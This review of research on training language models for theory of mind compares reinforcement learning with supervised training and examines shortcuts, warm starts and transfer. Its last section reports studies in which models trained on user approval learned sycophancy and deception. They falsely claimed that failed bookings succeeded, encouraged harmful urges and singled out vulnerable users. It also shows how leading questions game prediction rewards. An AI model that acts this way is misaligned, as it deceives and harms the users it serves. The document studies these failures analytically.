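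Supervised training lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, almost to zero, while reinforcement learning left them about where they were. This is probably because a model trained to reply only with an answer, such as "the red basket", no longer works through problems of any kind.

Zhong and colleagues got the opposite result on OpenToM, one of the datasets that passed their shortcut audit. The table shows the accuracy of their 7B model. The last column is for a version that answers without written reasoning.

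| OpenToM questions | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement learning with reasoning | Reinforcement learning without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 50.7% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.7% |
| Second-order | 45.7% | 77.3% | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| Attitude | 36.0% | 65.0% | 76.0% | 36.0% |
| All | 46.4% | 83.1% | 89.1% | 78.7% |

About three quarters of the six-point lead over supervised training comes from second-order questions, and the rest comes from questions about a character's attitude. First-order questions contribute nothing. The overall score averages seven question types, of which three are first-order, three are second-order and one is about attitude. Zhong and colleagues attribute the lead almost entirely to second-order questions, which slightly overstates their share.

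Reinforcement learning's lead over supervised training also varies by dataset. It was about 7.5 points on questions that combine text and video, but only 2.1 on ToMATO, a set of questions about conversations. Within ToMATO, the lead was largest on intentions (3.6 points) and desires (3.3). Supervised training was 1.2 points better on emotions, which counts slightly against using reinforcement learning to train empathy.

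Zhong and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Lu's team to the training data. Lu's models trained on Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, both of which failed the audit, and in Zhong's own runs on ExploreToM, supervised training also did slightly better than reinforcement learning with reasoning. This makes sense because if a simple rule gives the answer, a model can learn the rule directly from the correct answers, and writing out its reasoning only adds chances to go wrong.

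I don't think the data can be the whole explanation, though.

Oh and colleagues compared supervised training on bare answers with reinforcement learning on free-form reasoning across four benchmarks, and the averages were almost identical, at 66.7% and 67.0%. On OpenToM, supervised training scored higher at four of five model sizes, even though that dataset passed the audit. However, Oh and colleagues used only OpenToM's yes/no questions about whether an object is still in its original place. Zhong's largest gain, from 68% to 85%, was on second-order questions that ask for the exact location. Reinforcement learning may have an advantage only when the questions are hard enough for the reasoning to matter.

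### Reinforcement learning without written reasoning

The last column of the OpenToM table gives results for the model without written reasoning, to test whether the reasoning matters. This version scored 10.4 points lower than the version with reasoning and 4.4 points lower than the model with supervised training. On ToMATO, it scored 3.1 points lower than the version with reasoning. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the logical turns in these questions are hard for the model to handle unless it writes them down.

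On OpenToM, the 3B model scored 77.4% after supervised training and 60.1% after reinforcement learning without reasoning. Both versions answer without writing out any reasoning, so the need for written reasoning can't explain the 17-point difference.

The results on attitude questions suggest another explanation. These questions are about whether a character feels positive, neutral or negative about something, so guessing gets about a third of them right. Without reasoning, the 7B model scored 36% on them both before and after training. This question type accounts for nearly all of the model's shortfall compared with supervised training.

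A model that answers in one word may give the same word almost every time. If it says "neutral" in 99% of rollouts, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain any other answer, and the model learns nothing from the rest. Written reasoning adds variety, because different chains of thought can lead to different answers. Supervised training doesn't need variety, since the answer key supplies the right word. Zhong and colleagues don't report how varied the answers were, so this explanation is a guess. A short warm start on attitude questions would be a good way to test it.

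### Fine-tuning on conversations that went well

The supervised data in these comparisons consisted mostly of bare answers. Dialogue has no answer key, so someone has to decide which replies the model should imitate. Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, choose them by looking ahead in the conversation. Their system, ToMA, has no reinforcement learning stage, but it selects replies using a score, much as reinforcement learning uses a reward.

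In one of their scenarios, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket. One wants to keep it and the other wants to share. The training data comes from conversations like this, cut off after at most four turns:

1. The model writes two hypotheses about the mental states involved, such as that the friend is cold and uncomfortable.
2. It writes two possible replies for each hypothesis, which makes four candidates.
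3. For each candidate, the model and a simulated partner continue the conversation for up to four more turns.
4. A judge model scores how well each speaker achieved their goal, from 0 to 10, and the program averages the two scores.
5. The program keeps every candidate that averages at least 9. If there is none, it keeps the best of the four.

The model then trains on two tasks. It learns to write the chosen hypothesis from the conversation, and to write the chosen reply from the conversation and the hypothesis.

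Averaging the two scores discourages selfish tactics. If one friend talks the other out of the blanket and the scores are 10 and 4, the average is 7, and the candidate will probably lose to a compromise that gives both an 8. Keeping the best candidate even from a bad group means every conversation contributes a training example, whereas GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward would get no training signal from four failures. But the model sometimes learns to copy a mediocre reply as a result.

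Hwang and colleagues tested ToMA on Sotopia, a collection of role-played social situations. The table shows the average goal score out of 10 on the full test set of 450 conversations.

| Version | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.25 | 7.26 |
| Untrained, prompted to write mental states | 5.93 | 7.30 |
| Trained on replies only | 6.60 | 7.43 |
| Trained on mental states only | 6.69 | 7.46 |
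| Trained on both (ToMA) | 6.84 | 7.67 |

Training helped the small model a lot and the larger one modestly. Adding mental states to the training on replies raised scores by only about 0.24 points at either size. The difference was larger on the 70 hardest conversations, where the 7B model scored 5.70 after training on replies only and 6.32 after training on replies and mental states. Models that wrote down mental states also generally did better at preserving the relationship between the speakers.

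These scores come from conversations in which the same model played both sides, which may be easier than talking with an unfamiliar partner. The selection also doesn't check whether a hypothesis is true. If the model wrongly decides that the friend is angry, and its reply happens to lead to a good compromise, the wrong hypothesis goes into the training data. ToMA would make a reasonable first policy for reinforcement learning, since it already writes a guess about the other person before replying, but it would carry over some of these mistakes.

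### How much a warm start adds

Theory-of-mind studies that use a supervised warm start rarely report what happens without it. Oh and colleagues do, for their models that write an if-then rule before answering. For each benchmark, they set aside 100 examples with rules written by GPT-5 mini. They fine-tuned on 70 to 83 of these until at least 95% of the outputs had a valid format, and used the rest to check progress. Then they ran GRPO with groups of eight outputs.

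On average, the warm start added 5.95 points. The table shows one set of runs on Hi-ToM.

| Model | Free-form reasoning, no warm start | Rules, no warm start | Rules, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.1% | 10.0% | 17.8% |
| 1.5B | 33.9% | 38.9% | 46.1% |
| 3B | 32.2% | 38.9% | 46.7% |
| 7B | 44.4% | 45.6% | 60.0% |
| 14B | 56.7% | 58.9% | 65.6% |

The test set has only 180 questions, so any one of these differences could be partly luck, but the warm start helped at all five sizes.

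In the study's main result, writing rules beats free-form reasoning by 7.2 points, but only the rule-writing models had a warm start. Without it, they were only 0.84 points ahead on average across the four benchmarks. Most of the advantage therefore depends on the warm start, and nobody knows how well free-form reasoning would have done with one.

It is also unclear what the warm start taught. Its stated purpose was to teach format, but a 14B model should have little trouble writing a sentence that contains "if", and the 14B model still gained almost seven points on Hi-ToM. It may have learned something from GPT-5 mini about which facts belong in a rule. But copying rules wasn't enough by itself. Models trained only on rules and answers, without reinforcement learning, averaged 61.4%, compared with 66.7% for models trained on the answers alone.

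Other recent pipelines combine the two stages without separating their effects. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to comfort or advise a simulated user whose needs change during the conversation. The model first gets supervised training on replies that match the user's current need, then GRPO. Over both stages, the average score for the user's emotional and cognitive state rose from 58.9 to 79.1. The main ablation removes parts of the reward but keeps the supervised stage, so it doesn't show how much of the 20-point rise came from each stage.

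*ZenGen* (2026) runs supervised training and reinforcement learning twice. The 8B model's average over five social-reasoning benchmarks rose from 64.9% to 68.7% after the first round and 72.6% after the second. Since each round includes both methods, these figures can't separate their effects either.

*ZenGen* does offer two other ways around the problem of uniform groups. One is to choose the questions instead of changing the model, by keeping only those that the current model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. The other is to have a stronger model, the teacher, grade every token that the student writes during reinforcement learning:

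advantage of a token = advantage of the answer − λ × [log π(student) − log π(teacher)]

The two π terms are the probabilities the student and the teacher assign to that token, and λ sets the teacher's influence. If the student assigns a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.1, the token's advantage falls by 1.61λ. This adjustment still applies when all eight answers are wrong and the first term is zero.

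Outside theory of mind, a warm start can also hurt performance. In *VideoAuto-R1* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about videos, fine-tuning on written reasoning before reinforcement learning lowered final scores on three benchmarks by 2.9 to 6.9 points, compared with reinforcement learning alone. The suggested reason is that modern models already know the format and most of the facts, while examples of reasoning are often noisy. By contrast, in *AdaTooler-V* (2025), which trains models to use image and video tools, skipping the warm start made the models worse because they had trouble producing coherent sequences of tool use early in training.

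These results are compatible if a warm start helps mainly when the task requires something the model doesn't already do. Writing an if-then rule about someone's belief is more unusual than thinking aloud, which may be why the warm start helped Oh's models. On this view, a warm start would do less for an instruction-tuned model that only has to reason freely and name a container.

### Habits that reinforcement learning strengthens

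A warm start can pass on the teacher's weaknesses too. The MindZero researchers suspect this happened with their 3B Llama model. A model can also copy the form of good reasoning without the content. In one story from Oh and colleagues, Noah leaves a patio while a sweater is in a bucket, and Hannah then moves it to a pantry. Their trained 0.5B model correctly answered that Noah would look in the bucket, but the rule it gave was "If Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket." This output still earns the full reward, so GRPO makes such nonsense more likely. When the researchers gave rules from their smallest models to GPT-4o-mini, its accuracy fell.

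The same thing can happen with a dataset's shortcut. Suppose that after a warm start, six of eight rollouts use a shortcut that gives the right answer. The other two try to track what each character believes, but only one of them gets the right answer. The seven right answers each get an advantage of 0.38, and the wrong one gets −2.65. The advantages add up to 2.27 for the shortcut rollouts and −2.27 for the belief-tracking rollouts, so training favors the shortcut.

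If the warm start is so strong that all eight rollouts use the shortcut, they will probably all give the same answer. The group then provides no training signal, even on questions where the shortcut fails, so reinforcement learning can't correct the shortcut unless some rollouts try something else.

The best protection is to clean the examples before training. *ZenGen* removes repeated reasoning templates and checks whether a model can still answer with the story, the question or the answer options removed. This check might catch the first-exit rule for Hi-ToM, because that rule ignores the names in the question. It would probably miss the rule based on the outermost character's exit, which needs both the story and a name from the question. The pipeline also discards reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, but this doesn't remove shortcuts that give the right answer.

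## Whether the learned skill transfers to new tests and conversations

Researchers test trained models on tasks that differ from the training tasks in content, format or setting, and call any improvement there transfer. A person who can work out what others believe can do so in an unfamiliar story or when the question takes a different form, but a shortcut usually stops working when the test changes. For example, a model that has learned to name the last container mentioned fails when that container is the wrong answer.

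The results range from nearly complete transfer to none. Transfer depends largely on how different the new task is, and even changes that don't alter the story's events can affect it.

### The same stories with new wording or new questions

Lu and colleagues trained their models on bare ExploreToM stories, which only list who entered, who left and what they moved. ExploreToM also has a prose version, which adds details such as dim light, stacked boxes and the smell of old fabric. After training, the 7B model correctly answered 91.65% of the questions about bare stories but only 74.77% of those about prose stories. All five models scored between 15 and 21 percentage points lower on the prose stories.

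The trained models still did much better on the prose than before training, when they scored 41% to 55%. The prose is also somewhat harder, since GPT-4o, which had no such training, scored five points lower on it. But descriptive detail doesn't change who saw what, so the score of a model that had learned to track beliefs shouldn't fall this much.

Sarangi and Salam trained Qwen2.5-7B on FANToM questions that offer two answers about what a character believes. They then tested it on questions about the same text that ask for a list, such as everyone in the conversation who knows a certain fact. Training raised accuracy on the two-answer questions from 27% to 91.5%, but accuracy on the list questions fell from 43% to 40.9%.

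Guessing would get half of the two-answer questions right, so the untrained model, which scored 27%, must have favored the wrong answer. It may have reported whatever people said in the conversation, even when the character wasn't there to hear it. Reversing that tendency alone would raise the score to 73%. Most of the gain could therefore come from a new preference between two kinds of answer, which wouldn't help with questions that ask for a list.

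A list should also magnify any real improvement. Suppose a list counts only if it is right about all four participants. A model that judges each person correctly 80% of the time gets about 41% of the lists right, while one that does so 95% of the time gets about 81%.

The average stayed flat while two of the scores moved in opposite directions. The untrained model scored 38% on listing who knows a piece of information and 48% on listing who could answer a certain question. All four models with FANToM in their training data did better on the first task (between 41% and 49%) and worse on the second (between 35% and 47%). Both lists depend on who was present when the topic came up, so tracking that better should have raised both scores.

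### From first-order to second-order beliefs

A model can also be tested on more deeply nested beliefs than it trained on. A crude rule works best on Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, so the impressive results there may not show this kind of transfer. Zhong and colleagues ran a more informative experiment on OpenToM and ToMATO, which both passed their shortcut audit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B only on first-order questions, then tested it on second-order ones.

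| Training on first-order questions | OpenToM, first order | OpenToM, second order | ToMATO, first order | ToMATO, second order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 45.7% | 73.0% | 62.2% |
| Supervised | 93.0% | 65.3% | 88.1% | 81.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 95.0% | 74.3% | 89.3% | 84.8% |

Reinforcement learning on both first- and second-order questions raised second-order accuracy on OpenToM to 87.7%. Training on first-order questions alone gave about two thirds of that gain. The most convincing evidence comes from questions that ask exactly where a character thinks an object is, because a model can't easily guess the name of a place. Accuracy on these questions rose from 33% to 59% with reinforcement learning and to 44% with supervised training.

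On ToMATO, reinforcement learning scores only three points higher than supervised training. About three quarters of the gap comes from questions about what one person thinks another knows. The two methods tie on questions about desires and emotions.

Some of this transfer may not involve nested beliefs. In one OpenToM story, James throws a plum in the bin while Lorenzo watches. A model asked whether Lorenzo thinks that James thinks the plum is still in the cupboard can correctly answer no by considering only what James thinks. The same shortcut fails in another story, where Sophie and Frank see an onion in a box and Frank moves it after Sophie leaves. Sophie thinks that Frank thinks the onion is still in the box, but Frank knows it has moved.

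Zhong and colleagues don't report how many of their second-order questions are like the one about the plum. They had three PhD students review the mistakes of their fully trained models. In about half of the genuine mistakes, the model had lost track of the relevant person or object, for example by treating a second-order question as a first-order one. If the plum type is common, the 74.3% overstates how well the model handles nesting.

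### The same puzzles in new settings

Changing the setting hardly hurt the models trained with reinforcement learning. Zhong and colleagues trained a vision-language model on MMToM questions set in an apartment. They then tested it in five other worlds, including outer space, the Wild West and a medieval castle. Accuracy was 83.3% in the apartment and averaged 80.9% elsewhere. The model with supervised training fell from 74.3% to 67.0%. (The paper prints 68.99% for that last average, but the five scores behind it average 66.99%.)

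Another test used OpenToM's household stories, which GPT-5 had rewritten to take place in a hospital, a museum and an airport. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 88.2% on the rewritten stories, down from 89.1% on the originals, and the supervised model scored 76.0%, down from 83.1%.

This is good evidence that the first model had not memorized household vocabulary, but it does not test whether the model understands what people do in hospitals. Zhong and colleagues motivate the experiment by noting that opening a fridge may suggest hunger at home but a search for medicine in a hospital. But their rewrites of OpenToM keep the logic of each story, so an action means the same thing in the hospital version as in the household one. Any method that works from the sequence of events, whether sound reasoning or an undiscovered shortcut, should still work on the rewritten stories.

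### Seven training mixes and a dataset nobody trained on

Testing on a new dataset changes the stories, the questions and the answer format at once. Sarangi and Salam trained seven copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one on each combination of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, with 900 questions from each dataset in the mix. They used OpenToM only for testing. Bold scores in the table are for datasets in the training mix.

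| Training mix | Hi-ToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 27.0% | 57.5% | 59.2% | 43.0% |
| Hi-ToM | **82.9%** | 18.5% | 56.9% | 59.9% | 45.8% |
| FANToM | 41.7% | **91.5%** | 54.4% | 59.9% | 40.9% |
| ExploreToM | 37.1% | 14.5% | **85.1%** | 60.0% | 43.2% |
| Hi-ToM and FANToM | **71.7%** | **93.0%** | 59.5% | 61.8% | 44.0% |
| Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | **81.2%** | 24.0% | **83.2%** | 61.2% | 45.9% |
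| FANToM and ExploreToM | 42.5% | **91.0%** | **79.0%** | 56.9% | 43.6% |
| All three | **81.2%** | **92.0%** | **81.1%** | 59.4% | 41.8% |

Every bold score is far above the untrained model's, but eight of the nine other scores in the first three columns are below the untrained model's. On OpenToM, the trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model. Training on more datasets didn't help either, since the model trained on all three scored 59.4%.

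The OpenToM test has about 600 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about four points. The test could therefore miss a small benefit, but not a gain of ten points.

The baseline in the first row is an untrained model told to reason before answering, as the trained models do. Without that instruction, the same model scored only 29.6% on the FANToM lists and 55.3% on OpenToM. Compared with those lower scores, every mix would have seemed to transfer, with gains of 11 to 16 points on the lists, but most of that gain would have come from reasoning before answering.

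Averages can also hide gains on particular kinds of question. Training on FANToM alone raised accuracy on OpenToM's first-order location questions from 79% to 90%. But there were only 100 of these questions, and accuracy was 74% when the training data also included ExploreToM.

The earlier version of the study describes accuracy on the unfamiliar tests as stagnant throughout training. In the abstract of the published version (Findings of ACL 2026), Sarangi and Salam report some improvements but say that these "occur unpredictably across the training run" and don't carry over to other unfamiliar benchmarks. The main conclusion of both versions is that small models fail to develop a general theory of mind through this training.

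When gains are unpredictable, reporting the best of several versions of a model saved during training can overstate the improvement. If ten versions are equally good and each score has an independent random error of about two points, the best score will be about three points too high. Sarangi and Salam avoided this in the earlier version by using questions from the training datasets to choose which saved model to test.

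### Larger gains on ToMi

Lu and colleagues found much more transfer. They trained on Hi-ToM and ExploreToM and tested on ToMi, which was not in their training data.

| Model | Untrained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 29.4% | 54.3% | 77.8% |
| 1.5B | 54.1% | 75.9% | 76.3% |
| 3B | 47.8% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| 7B | 54.7% | 74.0% | 80.9% |
| 7B-1M | 54.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

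Reinforcement learning raised ToMi scores by 19 to 32 points, which is unlikely to be noise, and four of the five models beat GPT-4o's 62.0%. But ToMi is barely a new kind of test for a model that has trained on Hi-ToM, because the stories in both use the same sentence templates and put underscores in the names of containers. In a typical Hi-ToM story, Olivia moves the tangerine to the "blue_pantry" and exits the playroom. In a typical ToMi story, Amelia moves the jeans to the "treasure_chest" and exits the hall.

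ToMi also failed the audit by Zhong and colleagues. Two rules for its factual questions, about where the object is now and where it was at the start, reach 75% accuracy without tracking any beliefs. All but the smallest of the models trained with reinforcement learning scored 74% to 81%, at most six points more than the two rules. Lu and colleagues give only one overall score for ToMi, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from questions about beliefs.

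The ExploreToM experiments by Sclar and colleagues fit the same pattern. Their fine-tuned Llama model improved a lot on ToMi and Hi-ToM, where characters also walk in and out of rooms and move things. Its scores on BigToM, OpenToM and FANToM stayed level or rose slightly.

### From OpenToM to ToMATO and ExploreToM

Zhong and colleagues trained on OpenToM instead, and tested the model on two other datasets.

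| Training on OpenToM | ToMATO | ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Supervised | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 70.4% | 71.0% |

Reinforcement learning improved both scores, whereas supervised training lowered one by more than ten points. This is a real advantage for reinforcement learning, although supervised training on short answers may just have taught the model habits that don't suit ToMATO's multiple-choice format.

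The larger gain, nine points on ExploreToM, is harder to interpret. Because ExploreToM failed the audit, a model could improve on it by reasoning better about beliefs or just by getting better at finding where things are in a story. The reason to distrust ExploreToM as training data is also a reason not to treat a higher score on it as evidence of reasoning.

ToMATO passed the audit, so its result is more reliable, but training on OpenToM raised the ToMATO score by only 2.9 points. Training on ToMATO itself raised the score by 22.5 points, to 90.0%, so training on OpenToM produced about an eighth of that gain. Zhong and colleagues caution that the datasets differ in their stories, question templates and labels, so these scores don't measure the transfer of theory of mind alone.

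### Training data built for the purpose

All of these studies used tests as training data. Hou, Huang and colleagues (2026) object to this practice in *ToM-Synth* and built a training set from scratch. They combined 36 kinds of mental-state question, such as hidden emotions or false beliefs about a location, with 96 social situations and two formats, story and dialogue, for a total of 6,912 combinations. A typical combination is a question about hidden emotions in a workplace meeting, told as a dialogue.

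Claude Opus 4.5 wrote four multiple-choice questions for each combination. The researchers told it to make the wrong options plausible, avoid making the right one longer, and show mental states through behavior instead of stating them. They then balanced how often each letter was correct and dropped 1,703 questions that were ambiguous or where Gemini 3 Pro disagreed with Claude's answer, leaving 25,856 for training with GRPO.

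They tested four models on eight existing benchmarks: six for theory of mind, one for emotional intelligence and one for social common sense. The table shows the averages, along with the gains on the two benchmarks that passed the audit by Zhong and colleagues.

| Model | Average before | Average after | Gain on OpenToM | Gain on ToMATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 62.9% | 6.1 | 7.2 |
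| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.9% | 60.9% | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66.3% | 68.6% | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.6% | 69.6% | 4.9 | 10.7 |

The gains are modest, but all 32 scores went up, whereas Sarangi and Salam's results were mixed. None of the training questions came from these benchmarks, so the gains are the best evidence that training on written questions can transfer to other datasets.

It is less clear whether the transferred skill was theory of mind. The 7B model also gained 7.6 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which Hou and colleagues present as a bonus. That is more than its average gain on the eight social benchmarks. The training probably also taught something general, such as working through the options more carefully or answering in the required format, since practice with hidden emotions in meetings should not help with chemistry. A fair comparison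 would need a second model, trained the same way on the same number of questions unrelated to people.

Hou and colleagues also compared training on 12 kinds of mental-state question with training on 36, keeping the total at 27,648 questions. Using 36 kinds raised the average score by 1.3 to 2.3 points in all four models. This suggests that a model gains more from a new kind of situation than from more examples of the same kind.

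### Rewarding attention to the order of events

Another approach keeps the dataset and changes the reward. In *Reality vs Counterfactual*, Hou, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B vision-language model to answer questions about short first-person videos, covering the camera wearer's goals, beliefs and next actions. A model can often guess a goal from a single frame, such as one showing a hand on a kettle, without following the sequence of actions, so the researchers wanted to reward models for using the sequence.

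For each question, the model answers several times with the frames in order and several times with the frames shuffled. If p is the share of correct answers with ordered frames and p′ the share with shuffled frames, each correct answer to the ordered version earns an extra 0.3 when

p > 0.8 × p′

The bonus is meant to reward answers that depend on the order of events, but the factor of 0.8 makes the condition very lenient. Suppose the model is right in five of eight tries with ordered frames and six of eight with shuffled ones. It still gets the bonus despite doing better with the shuffled frames, because 0.625 is more than 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The researchers chose a factor below 1 because it gave slightly better scores and more frequent rewards, but it also means a model can ignore the order completely and still get the bonus most of the time.

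On new questions from the training dataset, plain GRPO raised accuracy from 54.7% to 82.7%, and the contrastive reward raised it to 84.7%. On a different set of first-person videos, the untrained model scored 51.7%, plain GRPO 52.5% and the contrastive method 57.5%.

Plain GRPO gained 28 points on familiar material and less than one point elsewhere, much like Sarangi and Salam's result. The contrastive method's five-point advantage on the outside test is encouraging, but that test used only 120 videos. If each video came with one question, as the percentages suggest, the three models got 62, 63 and 69 right, and a difference of six questions could easily be luck.

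### Conversations

All these tests consist of questions with a correct answer, so they measure literal rather than functional theory of mind, a limitation Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence on conversation comes from models trained on conversations.

Wang and colleagues trained RLVER's models on emotional support and also tested them on "chit-chat", their term for everyday conversations about more general topics.

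| Model | Emotional support score | Chit-chat score | Chit-chat failures (final mood below 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3 | 37.8 | 58% |
| PPO, no reasoning | 61.7 | 53.4 | 37% |
| PPO, reasoning | 79.2 | 62.1 | 30% |
| GRPO, no reasoning | 68.3 | 49.2 | 40% |
| GRPO, reasoning | 72.0 | 53.0 | 42% |
| OpenAI o3 | 62.7 | 83.0 | 9% |

The best model gained 66 points in emotional support and 24 in chit-chat. The untrained model had more room to improve in emotional support, but that explains only part of the difference, since training closed 76% of the gap to a perfect score in emotional support and 39% in chit-chat.

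The comparison with o3, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, shows how specialized the 7B model had become. It beat o3 by 16.5 points in emotional support but lost by 21 points in chit-chat, so the emotional support result alone would overstate its general conversational skill.

Chit-chat is a fairly easy test of transfer because it applies the same simulated-user framework to new topics. If the simulated user rates warm replies highly on any topic, a warmer model will score higher in both settings. EIBench's model, which was trained with a different simulator and scenarios, gained only about 12 points on RLVER's emotional-support benchmark.

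BASIS includes a test on cultural misunderstandings, a domain absent from the training data. With ten turns of history, the score on this test rose from 24.8 to 33.8, about as much as the solution scores rose in the training domains.

This looks like nearly complete transfer between subjects that have little in common, cultural customs and Python environments. However, much else stayed the same, including the answer format, the kind of judge, and the fact that the user was mistaken about something. A model that had merely learned to doubt the user's explanation and look for another one would improve in every domain. That habit would help the Python user, but it would annoy users who are right.

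Language models wrote the users' side of the conversations behind both results, so neither result can show whether the skill transfers from simulated users to real people.

### Data, model size and similarity

These studies disagree partly because of poor training data. All three datasets in Sarangi and Salam's mixes failed the shortcut audit. Their experiment shows only that one small model did not learn a generalizable theory of mind from this data, while their title claims that small models do not learn one through reinforcement learning. Training the same 7B model on ToM-Synth's questions raised its OpenToM score by 4.6 points, while training on the seven mixes changed it by between −2.3 and +2.6 points. ToM-Synth also had roughly ten times as many questions as the largest mix, so quantity could explain some of the difference.

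The effect of model size is harder to assess because, apart from ToM-Synth's two largest models, every trained model in these transfer tests had at most about 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The 32B and 72B models gained less on average than the smaller ones, but they also started with higher scores. Training reduced mistakes by 20% for the 8B Llama model, 13% for the 7B Qwen model, 7% for the 32B model and 12% for the 72B model. The skill therefore still transfers in larger models, but not clearly better than in smaller ones. These tests don't include a large model trained on Sarangi and Salam's mixes, which would settle the question.

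Similarity between training and test explains more about transfer than data quality or model size does. The best evidence is the OpenToM training by Zhong and colleagues, because the model size, training data and method were the same throughout and so can't explain differences between the test results. The model kept 98% of its gain over the untrained model when GPT-5 moved the stories to hospitals, museums and airports. On ToMATO, it got only about 13% of the gain that training on ToMATO would have given.

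For someone building an assistant, the choice of training material therefore matters more than the exact reward. Training on stories about hidden onions and plums will probably help with other stories about hidden objects. Training on conversations with people who are wrong about their software, and some who are right, is a safer way to help the user who wants to reinstall a Python package.

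## Rewards that favour pleasing or steering the user

A model that understands people well in unfamiliar conversations can still use that skill badly. It may work out what a user believes and then agree, because agreement raises its reward. The reward can therefore encourage the wrong response even when the model understands the user, whereas a shortcut lets a model score well without that understanding.

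The most familiar result is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Because users are often right, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, where a model endorses a claim it should have corrected or questioned.

### Inferring a state, improving it and serving the person

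Suppose someone wants to put their savings into a café and feels anxious because a friend called the plan weak. The friend is right, since the rent would take most of the income.

| Reply | Reads the person correctly | Mood afterwards | Serves their interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your friend's doubts hurt, but you know best. Go for it." | Yes | Better | No |
| "Your friend's doubts hurt, but they're right about the rent." | Yes | Probably worse | Yes |
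| "The rent is too high. Don't sign." | No sign of it | Worse | Yes |

A reward for inferring the person's state can't distinguish between the first two replies. A reward for improving that state, such as RLVER's emotion score, would be higher for the first. Only a reward for serving the person's interests would be higher for the second than the first, but nobody can compute it at the end of a chat because the café would take months to fail.

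Psychiatrists face a similar problem with delusions. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes the clinical principle of validating a patient's distress without validating the false belief behind it. For example, a psychiatrist can say that it must be frightening to feel watched without agreeing that anyone is watching. Acknowledging the fear and agreeing with the belief might each calm the patient, so both could get the same mood score.

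### Leading questions

Rewards for prediction have a different weakness. Suppose a model asks the user a question, predicts the answer and earns the log of the probability it gave to the actual reply. If the user is equally likely to say yes or no, the best the model can do is to predict 50% for each, which earns

0.5 × log 0.5 + 0.5 × log 0.5 = −0.69

Now suppose the model asks a leading question instead, such as "You'd agree that the package is missing, wouldn't you?", and 95% of users say yes. The best expected score becomes

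0.95 × log 0.95 + 0.05 × log 0.05 = −0.20

The score has risen by about half a point, but the model understands the user no better. This example is invented, but the incentive is general. The best expected score is minus the entropy of the reply, so the model can always raise that score by making the reply more predictable.

The leading question makes the user harder to understand. A reply can't give more information about the user's beliefs than its entropy, which is at most 0.69 for the neutral question and 0.20 for the leading one. A reward for learning about the user, like the curiosity reward, would therefore tend to favor the neutral question.

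Training on recorded conversations avoids the problem, since those replies are already fixed.

Theorists had studied this kind of incentive before anyone trained chatbots this way. Krueger and colleagues (2020) wrote about auto-induced distributional shift, in which a learning system's own behavior changes the inputs it later receives. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite that work and other theory by Carroll and colleagues about people's changeable emotions, beliefs and preferences. They say it is unclear whether any proposed solution would be enough without unrealistic assumptions. Changeable preferences are especially difficult because if a model persuades someone to want something, that person's later approval doesn't show that the persuasion was good for them.

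Agreement can also change what the user believes. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that their theory is right, and assumes that an assistant is twice as likely to agree with a true theory as with a false one. If the user treats each agreement as independent evidence, five of them raise the 20% to 89%. But if the assistant agrees with everything, its agreement is not evidence for the theory, and the user's estimate should have stayed at 20%.

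That user is wrong about the assistant, but a better-informed user may not be safe either. *CoMPASS* (2026) reports that Chandra and colleagues used a Bayesian model to show that sustained sycophancy can drive even an ideally rational user into a delusional spiral, and that warning users is not a sufficient safeguard. The model shows that such spirals are possible in theory but doesn't measure how common they are.

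### Training on thumbs-up from simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a model is trained on its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. In each round, the model had conversations of only one or two turns with simulated users. The researchers then used a method called KTO to train it toward the conversations that received especially good feedback and away from those that received especially bad feedback.

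| Setting | What led to good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Making the harmful choice and enjoying it at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
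| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although in most settings the original model almost never behaved this way. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

These users were easy to exploit by design, and the researchers admit that the advice setting is unrealistic. They therefore ran the therapy setting again with a mixed population. Most users had backgrounds that suggested independence, and they gave good feedback to good advice. A minority had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful urges, while treating everyone else appropriately. It still did so when their backgrounds didn't directly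 describe them as gullible.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why 2% is enough. Suppose vulnerable users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and good advice 30%, while other users approve of encouragement 10% and good advice 80%.

| Policy | Approval from the vulnerable 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 30% | 80% | 79.0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
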